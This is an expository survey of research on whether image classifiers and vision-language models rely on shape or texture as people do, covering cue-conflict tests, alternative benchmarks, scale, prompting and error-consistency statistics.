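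The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the two treatments weren't equally severe. In the researchers' checks, where 1 is the untouched photograph, the bilateral filter left texture at 0.52, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left shape at 0.18. These numbers come from different formulas, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a network that keeps 80% of its accuracy after losing about half of the texture might keep much less after losing four-fifths of it.

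Shuffling also creates 10 straight seams across the picture, five in each direction, and a network might fail because of them. Brendel and Bethge's experiment suggests that the seams matter, because VGG-16 lost only about 11 points when they scrambled images by a method that leaves no grid. That loss is much smaller than ResNet-50's fall to 28% after shuffling, though the two networks differ. Burgert acknowledges that the filters only reduce a cue and may add artefacts of their own.

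The scoring rule was also strict, counting an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When the researchers accepted the most probable category instead, the ResNet-50's score without local shape rose from 28% to 36%, but the ranking of the cues stayed the same.

The choice of categories matters more for texture. A network needs little information about fur to tell a dog from a boat, but ImageNet also requires it to separate 120 breeds of dog. When the researchers applied the filter to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, relative accuracy averaged 62%, compared with 80% for 16 broad categories. Local shape still mattered more. Relative accuracy averaged 24% after shuffling, and for 88% of classes, accuracy fell more from the loss of local shape than from the loss of texture. The exceptions included zebra, corn, stone wall and spider's web.

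My reading of "not biased towards texture" is therefore narrower than the title suggests.

The ordinary ResNet-50 depends more on local shape than on texture, but a filter that lowers people's accuracy by 2% still lowers the model's by a fifth.

The table also suggests that these habits depend partly on training. Better training raised the ResNet-50's score without local shape from 28% to 62%, with no change of architecture. Part of that gain may come from training on pictures with missing patches, which resemble shuffled pictures. But training doesn't fully explain the habits, since EfficientNet scored only 24% despite modern training methods.

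Suppression doesn't require hybrid images such as a cat with elephant skin, so it also works on kinds of pictures that have no equivalent hybrid. Burgert trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical collections and five collections of aerial and satellite images. Most of the medical models did much worse without colour, which helps doctors diagnose stained tissue and skin lesions. (The chest X-rays were already grey.) The aerial and satellite models relied much more on texture than the models trained on everyday objects did, and less on local shape. Fields and residential areas are defined largely by their surface patterns, so a low reliance on shape doesn't indicate a fault in these models.

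### What the ratio hides

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* criticises the score as well as the images. Shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same 80% as one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

The researchers also object to the short list of permitted answers. If a network's best guess is "rabbit", which isn't one of the 16 categories, the test ignores it and takes the network's next guess that is on the list, perhaps "cat". With every label allowed, ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. The objection is weaker as a point about fairness, because people had the same 16 options, but it shows that the score often depends on a network's lower-ranked guesses.

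Their third criticism is that style transfer doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly or mix them in equal amounts. To check this, they compared how well networks recognised each class in the stylised shapes, in plain silhouettes and in edge drawings. Performance on the stylised shapes tracked performance on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, which suggests that the "shape" in the test is largely local contour. Performance on the stylised textures was also related to performance on the pure shapes, so the textures still contained some shape information.

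Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents the two cues in separate pictures. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries, with 300 source images each. The shape pictures show white contours on black. The texture pictures consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. Agreement among 66 raters was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. For each picture, the researchers find the position $r_i$ of the correct label in the network's ranking of all labels, and then average the reciprocals over $N$ pictures:

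$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A network scores 1 on a picture if it ranks the correct label first, 1/2 if it ranks it second and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. Its average over three such pictures would be about 0.50. Shape and texture are scored separately, so one score can rise without the other falling.

The researchers compared 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Twelve had undergone adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. Four of the 32 show how far the old and new scores can diverge:

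| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Photographs and stylised pictures | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Modern recipe that blends and distorts pictures | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Adversarial, with the largest changes | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network looks by far the most human-like on the old test, yet it is the worst of the four at recognising contours. The modern recipe produces the network that is best at recognising contours but has the lowest shape bias. Quantisation, which saves memory by storing a network's numbers less precisely, can also make a damaged network look more human-like on the old test. As the researchers went from 32 bits per number to 2, shape bias rose while accuracy and both sensitivities fell.

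Training on stylised pictures does raise shape sensitivity, as the 2018 result showed, but the size of the effect is less certain. Training on the same mixture of photographs and stylised pictures raised shape bias by 15 points on style-transfer images but by only two on the flat silhouettes of Cutler and colleagues.

The old score also correlates with accuracy in opposite directions depending on which networks are compared. More accurate networks had a lower shape bias among ResNet-50s with different training, but a higher one among different architectures with similar training. This reversal doesn't prove that the test is faulty, since the networks within each group differ for different reasons. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and the twelve adversarially trained networks probably account for much of the negative trend. On REFINED-BIAS, shape preference rose with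 accuracy in both groups, and sensitivity to each cue also rose with accuracy among the ResNet-50s.

Other results suggest that the new shape score tracks something real. BagNet-9, which can't combine information across more than 9 pixels, scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. Among CNNs, shape sensitivity rose with the width of the area that a unit can draw on, with a rank correlation of 0.94. CMT-B, a hybrid of convolution and attention, had the highest shape score among the architectures, 0.89, though its shape bias on the old images was just 30%. Of three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, only one showed a significant preference for shape on the old test, but all three did on the new one.

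REFINED-BIAS has weaknesses too. Its developers validated it partly by checking that its results matched their expectations, including that adversarial training shouldn't shift preference either way. Anyone who doubts that assumption has less reason to trust the benchmark. The developers also ran the suppression test on the same networks and judged it inadequate because its results didn't match those expectations, so critics of the cue-conflict test disagree about what should replace it.

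More importantly, REFINED-BIAS never puts shape and texture in conflict. It calculates "shape preference" as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, but the shape score comes from hourglasses and the texture score from strawberries. The imaginary network from the start of this section, which could use either cue perfectly but always followed texture, would score exactly one half. The benchmark measures which cues a network can use, but finding out which one it will follow requires some kind of conflict between them.

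### Same pieces, different object

Recognising an object from white contours still doesn't require grasping the whole object, since a distinctive ear or handle may be enough. Doshi and colleagues tested directly whether models grasp the whole, using pairs of pictures they call visual anagrams. The two pictures in a pair arrange the same 16 square pieces differently, to form a wolf and an elephant, for example.

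A diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step, produced the pairs. At each step, the program estimated how to make the pieces look more like a wolf in one arrangement and more like an elephant in the other, then combined the two estimates. The final set has 72 pairs from nine animal categories. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals:

$$\text{configural shape score} = \frac{\text{pairs with both pictures correct}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

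Random guessing would give 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network can't raise the score just by ignoring texture, as it can with shape bias.

High shape bias was a poor guide to the configural shape score. Training on stylised pictures, adversarial training and sparsity (keeping only the strongest responses in a layer) all raised shape bias substantially but left the configural shape score almost unchanged. Across the 86 models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide. A ViT trained on labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a model of the same size trained on images and captions, scored 77.8%, even though their accuracies were within two points of each other. The best models came close to human performance.

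An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Because both answers in a pair have to be right, a network that classified 41% of the individual pictures correctly would score about 17% if its successes were independent. The ResNet's score therefore need not mean that it was insensitive to arrangement in five pairs out of six. The anagrams also look like paintings in black on grey, a style that might reduce the accuracy of a network trained on photographs. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which Doshi and colleagues take as evidence that local cues, including those where pieces meet, can't solve the task. But the unfamiliar style could have lowered the BagNets' scores as well.

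Two further experiments strengthen the configural interpretation. In DINOv2, a ViT trained on unlabelled pictures, the configural shape score dropped sharply when the researchers let patches in a middle layer exchange information only with their closest neighbours. It barely changed when they blocked the close neighbours and left the distant patches available. They also compared networks' internal representations of different pictures. In ResNet-50, the representations of a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces were more alike than those of two wolves made of different pieces, right up to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring vision-language model, the representations of the two wolves were more alike by the later layers.

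An older measure that uses no paintings or category labels gives a similar result. In *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) compared a network's internal response to a photograph with its responses to two kinds of altered copy, one moved, turned or resized and the other cut up and shuffled. A good representation of shape should change little in the first case and a lot in the second. Their index is the network's tolerance of the first kind of change minus its tolerance of the second, and the ideal score is 1. Stylised training raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 81%, but its index only from 0.242 to 0.250.

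This partly answers the question that Baker and colleagues' rearranged silhouettes left open. Networks trained on stylised pictures get better at recognising contours but improve little at recognising how the parts fit together. Their high shape bias therefore probably comes more from pieces of outline than from whole objects.

### Preferring a cue and being able to use it

A network with a low shape bias may be unable to extract shape, or it may extract shape but give it little weight. Cutler and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by retraining ViT, the most shape-biased of their networks, to classify their textured objects by shape. In one version, they froze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer, so retraining could only change how much each existing feature counted.

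ViT named the shape in 62% of the shaded images before retraining and in 97.7% after two passes through the training pictures. It also reached 83.4% on the flat silhouettes, which weren't part of the retraining. ViT already had the features it needed, much as Hermann and colleagues had found that shape could be read from the inner layers of texture-biased CNNs. The result may somewhat overstate the network's ability, because the researchers held back a fifth of the pictures for validation rather than a fifth of the objects, so ViT had probably seen most of the 100 objects in other textures or from other angles. As the anagrams show, the shape information that a network already has may also be mostly local.

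The evidence that people and networks differ is stronger than the evidence that networks usually favor texture. In the same study, 125 students named the shape correctly in 87% of the flat silhouettes and 92% of the shaded images, while the networks scored 35% and 46%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the students knew which cue to name. But even if every texture answer on the flat silhouettes had counted as correct, the networks would have reached only about 61%. Neither style transfer nor background texture can explain this gap. The networks' unfamiliarity with such pictures might explain part of it, since the retrained ViT did better than the students on the shaded images, but the students needed only ten practice trials.

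People and networks also used shading differently. When the students saw objects from a typical angle, they were right 95% of the time with or without shading. From unusual angles, such as from behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained more from shading at typical angles (12 points) than at unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern seen in training photographs.

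That may be a limitation of learning from separate still pictures more than of neural networks in general. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026), networks that had learned from sequences of views, together with information about how the viewer was moving, matched human accuracy in experiments on 3D perception.

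## Does scale bring a human-like preference for shape?

The texture-biased networks of 2018 had learned from 1.3 million photographs. In 2023 a Google team trained ViT-22B, a vision transformer, on about 4 billion. It has 22 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest comparable image model before it. Its shape bias reached 87%, compared with 96% for people and 20–30% for most earlier models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the benefits of scale. The score was measured on the original, flawed style-transfer images, but so were the scores of the earlier models.

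### What grew in ViT-22B

The team first trained the network to predict the labels that a partly automatic process had given the 4 billion pictures, using a set of about 30,000 labels. The network went through the pictures about three times, at 224 by 224 pixels. The team then fine-tuned copies of it at three resolutions by continuing their training on ImageNet, the smaller, standard set. The 87% score is from the 384-pixel copy. The 224-pixel copy scored about 78% and the 560-pixel copy about 84%.

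Djolonga and colleagues don't explain this variation. In Google's blog post on the model, *Scaling vision transformers to 22 billion parameters*, Padlewski and Djolonga (2023) say only that not all the resolutions performed equally well. One possible cause is that the patches are always 14 pixels wide. A 224-pixel picture is 16 patches across and a 560-pixel picture is 40, so each patch covers a smaller piece of the object at the higher resolution. Another is that the network learned its position codes for a 16-by-16 grid, and the researchers had to stretch them to fit finer grids. It isn't obvious that either cause alone would make the score rise and then fall.

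The three copies also ranked differently on shape bias than on accuracy. Both Google papers on these models use model-vs-human, a public test collection. It contains 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, and people's answers to them. The 224-pixel copy had the lowest shape bias but the highest accuracy on these sets, 84%. The 384-pixel copy scored 80% and the 560-pixel copy 64%.

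A more serious problem for the claim about scale is the choice of smaller models. The largest ordinary vision transformer in the shape-bias comparison is ViT-L, with about 300 million parameters. A version of ViT-L trained on 14 million pictures had a shape bias of 42%, compared with 87% for ViT-22B. But ViT-22B has about 70 times as many parameters and learned from nearly 300 times as many pictures, so the increase could come from either. The team compared ViT-22B with ViT-e, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same pictures, in tests of depth perception and fairness, but ViT-e doesn't appear in the shape-bias results. Scoring ViT-e on the cue-conflict images, after the same fine-tuning, would be a simple way to isolate the effect of size.

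### Size, data, captions or architecture?

More data does not reliably bring a preference for shape. A ResNet-50 trained with about 100 million extra images stayed at 21%, and one trained with 940 million reached only about 29%:

| Model | Type | Training pictures | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 1.3 million | 21% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | about 100 million extra | 21% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 940 million | 29% |
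| ViT-L | transformer | 14 million | 42% |
| CLIP | transformer | 400 million, with captions | 57% or 80%, depending on the prompts |
| ViT-22B | transformer | 4 billion | 78–87%, depending on resolution |

Training on 940 million pictures raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on the 17 altered sets to 68%, compared with 56% for the standard version, but hardly changed its preference for shape. The obstacle might be the narrow effective reach of its small filters, or its size, since it has only about 25 million parameters. ViT-L got further toward a shape preference with a small fraction of the data, but it is both a transformer and about twelve times as large, so this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations either.

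Captions are not necessary for a human-like shape bias, because ViT-22B learned from labels alone, but they may help. Gavrikov and colleagues, whose study of vision-language models is described below, cite earlier work in which training on captions raised the shape bias of vision transformers but not of CNNs. SigLIP's high score on the visual anagrams also suggests that captions help. But SigLIP and CLIP were trained on many more images than the label-trained models they are usually compared with, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

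The last step of training, fine-tuning, also affects shape bias. ViT-22B's three fine-tuned copies share nearly all their training but differ by about nine points. The published scores all come from these copies, so they don't show whether fine-tuning on ImageNet, where small patches of texture are so useful, lowered the original network's shape bias.

The best-supported finding is that large transformers trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more usually prefer shape on this test. The evidence that size, architecture or amount of data alone produces this preference is much weaker. The ResNet-50 results rule out the simplest claim, that any network becomes human-like if it is trained on enough pictures.

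### CLIP's preference changes as it learns

Finished models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to separate the effects of those differences. Following a single model through training avoids this problem because its architecture and size stay fixed. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) follows a mid-sized OpenCLIP transformer this way, using copies saved at stages from the random starting weights to epoch 65.

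For each cue-conflict image, they gave the model two descriptions, one naming the shape's category and one naming the texture's, and recorded which the model matched more closely to the image. Because the model couldn't choose a third category, every image counted, unlike in the usual test. Texture bias was strong early in training and then declined. The model also became less sensitive to noise. Adding random specks to small photographs reduced its accuracy by the largest proportion in the early epochs.

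A third measure tested whether the distance between the model's internal representations of an original picture and a distorted copy matched people's ratings of how bad the distortion looked. Agreement with people peaked early and then fell, even as the model's choice of cue became more like theirs.

ViT-22B shows a similar split. It has the record shape bias, but it was the least human-like model on a test of fine visual detail. Djolonga and colleagues measured how well its internal distances match human judgments of which of two altered patches looks more like the original. It scored 64.9, well below all the other models in the comparison and barely above the 62.3 of a ViT-22B with random weights. This makes some sense if learning to recognise objects means learning to ignore detail. Whether scale makes vision more human-like therefore depends on the measure.

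Over CLIP's training, texture bias correlated with accuracy at −0.74 and with noise sensitivity at 0.62. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest a shared mechanism, in which the model learns local patterns first and more abstract features later. That is plausible, but they followed only one model, and any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will correlate.

Longer training also raised shape bias in Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50, so the trend may not be peculiar to CLIP.

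### Classifiers made from image generators

The models with the highest shape biases were not trained to classify images. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) used three text-to-image generators as classifiers and found shape biases of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. Individual people range from 92% to 99%.

A generator produces pictures from a label, whereas an ordinary classifier assigns a label to a picture. To classify a picture with a generator, the researchers therefore had to find the label that made the picture most likely. If all labels are equally common, Bayes' rule implies that this is also the most probable label given the picture.

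Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, like the one that made the visual anagrams. To classify a dog with clock texture, the program adds random noise to the picture and has the model clean it up under the prompt "A bad photo of a dog". It does the same for "clock" and the other categories. It repeats this with different amounts of noise and picks the label whose reconstructions come closest to the original:

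$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t\,\lVert x-\tilde{x}(x_t,y_k,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $x_t$ is the picture with noise $\epsilon$ added at level $t$, $\tilde{x}$ is the model's reconstruction under label $y_k$, and $w_t$ is the weight given to noise level $t$. Parti instead represents a picture as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with a sentence, and computes the probability of the sequence directly. Both methods need at least one run per category, so they are far too slow for practical use.

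All three generators are smaller than ViT-22B and learned from less data, so their scores can't be due to greater scale. Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise was the cause. Texture consists largely of fine detail, which noise hides first, so a model that has to work with noisy images should learn to rely on coarser structure. Across the models they compared, shape bias did correlate with accuracy on blurred pictures (at 0.59).

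They tested the idea by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias was 57% on clean pictures, compared with 21% for a standard ResNet-50, and rose to 78% when they added noise to the test pictures as well. The training clearly had an effect, though this network also trained for 300 epochs instead of the usual 90. The further rise to 78% is less impressive because it came from making the pictures harder to see, and accuracy on the 17 altered sets fell from 57% to 43%.

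Noise can't fully explain the preference for shape, because Parti doesn't use diffusion and still scored 92%. Low resolution might have raised Imagen's score, since it processed the pictures at only 64 by 64 pixels, but Stable Diffusion processed them at 512 by 512.

The wording of the prompts also affects the scores. CLIP scored 57% with the usual procedure, which phrases each category in 80 ways and combines the results. With a single prompt, as in the tests of the generators, it scored 80%, which reduces the generators' lead from 35 to 42 points to 12 to 19. Generation probably does favour shape. Two models trained in the opposite direction, to write captions for pictures, fell between the generators and most ordinary classifiers. But the generators differ from each other and from CLIP in data, size and language component, and Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute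 the result to a single factor.

### Changing the preference with a prompt

Chat assistants that accept pictures usually combine an image network, often from the CLIP family, with a language model. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested 23 such systems on the cue-conflict images in two ways. In one, they listed the 16 categories as lettered options and asked the model for the letter of the one that best described the image. In the other, they asked for a short description and used a separate text model to match it to the closest category.

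Most systems preferred shape, but less strongly than people do. For the models that could do both tasks, shape bias averaged 61.6% with lettered options and 63.9% with descriptions. The descriptions named one of the two cues less often (71% of images, compared with 79% with lettered options) because many were too generic to identify a category.

The language model changes the result somewhat. The complete systems' shape biases ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher than those of their image networks tested alone. Several systems share one image network, which allows a rough test of whether a larger language model brings more shape bias. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the difference from the image network fell from −0.2 points with a 7-billion-parameter language model to −2.7 with 13 billion and −3.9 with 34 billion. In the older LLaVA 1.5 family, it rose from +1.5 with 7 billion to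 +4.2 with 13 billion. Some of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance, and together they do not support the idea that a larger language model makes a system's vision more human-like.

In three systems whose internal probabilities were available, the model put almost all its confidence in one option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, shape and texture were the top two options for only 17.7% of images, so the cue the model did not choose was usually not its second choice either. Yet the image network must have passed on information about both cues, because changing the prompt could switch the answer to the other one.

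Gavrikov and colleagues first tried handwritten prompts, such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." They then automated the search with a language model, which proposed a prompt, received the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and tried to write a better one. With InternVL-Chat 1.1, the resulting prompts produced shape biases from 49% to 72%, with little change in how often the model named one of the two cues. The automated search steered models further toward texture than the handwritten prompts did, but only equally far toward shape. Neutral prompts often gave much the same result as prompts asking for shape, so shape seems to be these models' default.

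The prompt's effect depends on what its words mean, since replacing "shape" or "texture" with synonyms also moved the answers. The changes were less predictable for "texture", whose synonyms include "taste". A second experiment used pictures that blend the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another. The best prompts moved InternVL-Chat's preference for coarse structure only from 32.9% to 38.6%.

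The search used the same images to develop and score the prompts, so the 49% and 72% figures may not hold exactly for new images. The design is adequate for showing that such prompts exist, which was the researchers' aim. The closed models in the study, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are also several generations old. GPT-4V was an outlier, with more texture bias than most, and refused to answer about a tenth of the questions. None of these scores is a good guide to the leading systems of late 2026.

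### One network, several scores

The size of the prompt effect is easier to judge beside other changes that leave most or all of a network's training as it was:

| Observer | What changed | Lowest shape bias | Highest shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | Resolution used in fine-tuning | 78% | 87% |
| CLIP | 80 prompts or one | 57% | 80% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | Wording of the question | 49% | 72% |
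| ResNet-50 trained with noise | Clean or noisy test pictures | 57% | 78% |
| People | Told to use texture, or given no preference | about 70% | 96% |

A network's shape bias therefore depends partly on how it is used. A ten-point gap between two models may not reflect a lasting difference unless researchers used the same prompts, picture sizes and scoring for both. With one prompt, CLIP looks almost as shape-biased as ViT-22B, but with 80 it looks closer to ViT-L. The 80 prompts also raise its accuracy on the altered pictures from 55% to 71%, so CLIP is more accurate in the setup where it looks less human-like.

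No prompt in the study, however, brought InternVL-Chat anywhere near the 21% that a standard ResNet-50 scored. Training appears to limit the range of scores, and the prompt or test conditions determine where in that range a score falls. People behave similarly, as the last row of the table shows. Reporting a model's range over many prompts would be more informative than reporting a single number, and would also show whether the model can use texture when a task calls for it.

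### Recognising objects from fragments

Scale could also improve a network's skill at recognising shapes without changing its preference for them. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested this skill with pictures that contain no surface texture. They extracted the outlines of everyday objects in 12 categories from photographs and broke each outline into separate fragments. To recognise a pan, for example, an observer has to join its fragments into a continuous edge, a process called contour integration.

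The fragments were either short line segments that pointed along the edge or marks with no direction, called phosphenes. Each picture showed some or all of its fragments, at one of nine levels from 12% to 100%. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, half of them with each kind of fragment. With 35% of the fragments, they got about half the pictures right, compared with 8.3% expected from guessing.

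The models did far worse. Of the 1,038 in the study, 621 could answer directly because they output ImageNet labels, and only a few of these did better than chance. The researchers then helped all the models by training a simple classifier on each one's internal features, using 120 extra fragmented pictures at each level. On the fitted curves, doubling the number of fragments raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points for people, 6 for pretrained models with this classifier, and 3 for models without it.

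Across the 1,038 models, accuracy correlated more strongly with the amount of training data (0.81) than with the amount of computation per picture (0.33), and the type of architecture mattered less than either. Models began to approach human performance only with about 5 billion training pictures and the extra classifier. The exception was GPT-4o, which came close without any fitting.

This is stronger evidence that data matters than ViT-22B provides, because the researchers trained 514 of the models themselves, mostly small ones on small datasets, to fill in the lower end of the scale. At the upper end, the effect of data is still hard to separate from other factors, because the models with billions of training pictures also tend to be large and recent, and many learned from captions. The result needn't conflict with the ResNet-50 that was trained on 940 million pictures and still preferred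 texture, since this test measures skill and not preference.

Lonnqvist and colleagues also measured how much a model benefits from the direction of the fragments:

$$\text{integration bias} = \text{accuracy on segments} - \text{accuracy on phosphenes}$$

A model that recognises 60% of the segment pictures and 50% of the phosphene pictures has an integration bias of 10 points. People showed a clear integration bias, and so did the models, though theirs was smaller on average. The bias grew with the size of the training set (a correlation of 0.59), and models with a larger bias recognised more fragmented objects overall. Neuroscientists have usually attributed contour integration to sideways connections between neurons in the primary visual cortex. Most of these models have no equivalent connections, so a network can apparently learn something similar to contour integration from pictures.

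The researchers also argue that contour integration produces shape bias. They trained small ResNets on ImageNet plus fragmented pictures, and these networks had a higher shape bias than the ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures, though their performance on full-colour photographs dropped slightly. However, adding phosphene pictures alone also produced a higher shape bias than the stylised network's. Phosphene pictures remove texture, as segment pictures do, but phosphenes have no direction to integrate. A simpler explanation is that training on any pictures whose texture doesn't help identify the object pushes a network towards shape, as Stylized-ImageNet did.

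### New objects and slanted surfaces

All the cue-conflict tests use familiar categories, so a model may answer "cat" because it has seen so many cats. Psychologists avoid this by giving a made-up name to an unfamiliar object and asking which other objects share the name. Children and adults mostly choose by shape. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models the same kind of test. They generated 90 objects, some ordinary, some hybrids such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and some entirely new. They altered each one in up to 20 steps along 11 dimensions, including shape, texture, colour and background, which gave 19,176 images.

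Thirty people and five models (three small open models plus GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) saw an object with its invented name beside an altered copy, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the name fitted both. Both people and models accepted changes in texture more readily than changes in shape. It is hard to say whether twenty steps of added slime are a bigger change than twenty steps of bending, but the agreement between people and models is still informative because they rated the same kinds of pictures.

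However, the models also applied the names to objects that people rejected. They had trouble with new names for familiar things, and often still called a chair a chair after being told it was a "blomwich". A model can therefore rank kinds of change as people do but draw category boundaries differently, and a shape-bias score wouldn't reveal this difference.

Texture can also convey shape. On a surface covered in dots, the dots look smaller and flatter where the surface slants away. People can judge the angle from this alone, though they consistently underestimate it, typically seeing about 56% of the true slant. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, showed such surfaces to six families of open vision-language models. The models mostly answered with a few stock angles, such as 0° or 45°, regardless of the picture. Their typical error was above 40°, and they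 did no better than chance at telling a ridge from a valley, which people get right about 86% of the time. More detailed prompts and worked examples didn't help. Larger models differed in how much their answers varied, but they also kept to stock angles.

In the models the researchers examined, the image network's internal features tracked the slant, so the information was apparently lost between there and the written answer. Fine-tuning one 3-billion-parameter model on labelled examples cut its average error from 48° to under 5°, though its answers still clustered around certain values. It then told ridges from valleys 97% of the time, better than people do, but like people, it made more mistakes when the surface filled only a small part of the visual field.

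## Do larger models make the same mistakes as people?

A person and a model can both rely mainly on shape and still misidentify different pictures. The person may mistake a bear's outline for a dog's, while the model fails to identify a chair that anyone would recognise. Comparing mistakes picture by picture is therefore a separate test of whether a model sees as people do. The test requires pictures hard enough that people and models both get some wrong, but they don't have to be hybrid images.

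### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced the usual measure, error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy*. Under this measure, two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong labels differ.

Suppose one observer gets 80% of the pictures right and the other 70%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so they would agree on 62% by chance. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance agreement is

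$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $c_{obs}$ with this figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

If the two observers agree on 70% of pictures, kappa is (0.70 − 0.62)/0.38, about 0.21. Out of 100 pictures, they would both miss 10, instead of the 6 expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means their errors are unrelated, and a negative value means they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

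Raw agreement is misleading because it rises with accuracy. If two observers are each 95% correct and never miss the same picture, they still agree on 90% of pictures, but their kappa would be slightly below zero.

Kappa doesn't completely remove the influence of accuracy. In the example, one observer makes 20 mistakes in 100 pictures and the other makes 30, so the second gets at least 10 pictures wrong that the first gets right. Agreement therefore can't exceed 90%, and kappa can't exceed 0.28/0.38, or about 0.74. A wider gap in accuracy lowers this limit. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) points out that kappa is always zero if exactly one observer is perfect.

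Klein and colleagues also interpret kappa as the share of answers that one observer copies from another, if it responds independently the rest of the time. This interpretation holds when the two are equally accurate. It also holds for models of any accuracy if people get half the pictures right, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing pictures of that difficulty.

A low kappa suggests that two observers use different strategies, unless unequal accuracy caused it. A high kappa is weaker evidence that they share a strategy.

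### How much of the early gap was arithmetic?

The 2020 study compared 16 CNNs with people on the cue-conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes from the 2018 texture experiment. On the cue-conflict images, where the shape counted as the right answer, ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.068 with people, while people averaged 0.331 with each other. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080. The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with each other, with a kappa as high as 0.793 for two networks of different designs. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies.

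But given the accuracies in the paper, some of these scores had to be low. People named the shape on 78% of the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 on 18%. With that gap, kappa can't exceed about 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half of the maximum possible. On edge drawings, people were 87% correct and ResNet-50 was 14% correct, which caps kappa at about 0.05, so a near-zero score there is weak evidence about strategy.

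The comparison was fairer on silhouettes, where people were 75% accurate and ResNet-50 was 54% accurate. Those accuracies capped their error consistency, a measure of agreement beyond chance, at about 0.55. On these pictures, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet made more human-like errors, though ImageNet accuracy explained only a quarter of the variation in how human-like the errors were.

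The cap on kappa also complicates an apparent link between shape bias and human-like errors. Among networks trained with different amounts of stylised pictures, kappa on cue-conflict images rose from 0.068 to 0.195 as shape bias rose from 21% to 81%. Networks that name the shape more often are also more accurate on this test, which raises their cap.

### Fifty-two models and seventeen kinds of altered picture

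In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. Its human data, the model-vs-human collection, cover 90 people, 17 sets of altered pictures and 85,120 trials. In an earlier experiment on 12 of these kinds of alteration, different people had seen different pictures, so their individual errors could not be compared. The researchers repeated it with the same pictures for everyone and at least four people per set.

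The 52 models included 24 ordinary CNNs trained on ImageNet, 8 self-supervised networks, 5 adversarially trained ones and 5 vision transformers. The other ten were CLIP and nine CNNs trained on 14 million to 940 million images. The researchers computed kappa separately for each level of each alteration, then averaged the results. They left out the easiest level and any level where people's accuracy was below 20%.

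The best models matched or passed human accuracy on most of the 17 sets, but their errors still differed from people's. According to Klein and colleagues, people's average kappa with each other was roughly 0.2 higher than the models' average kappa with people.

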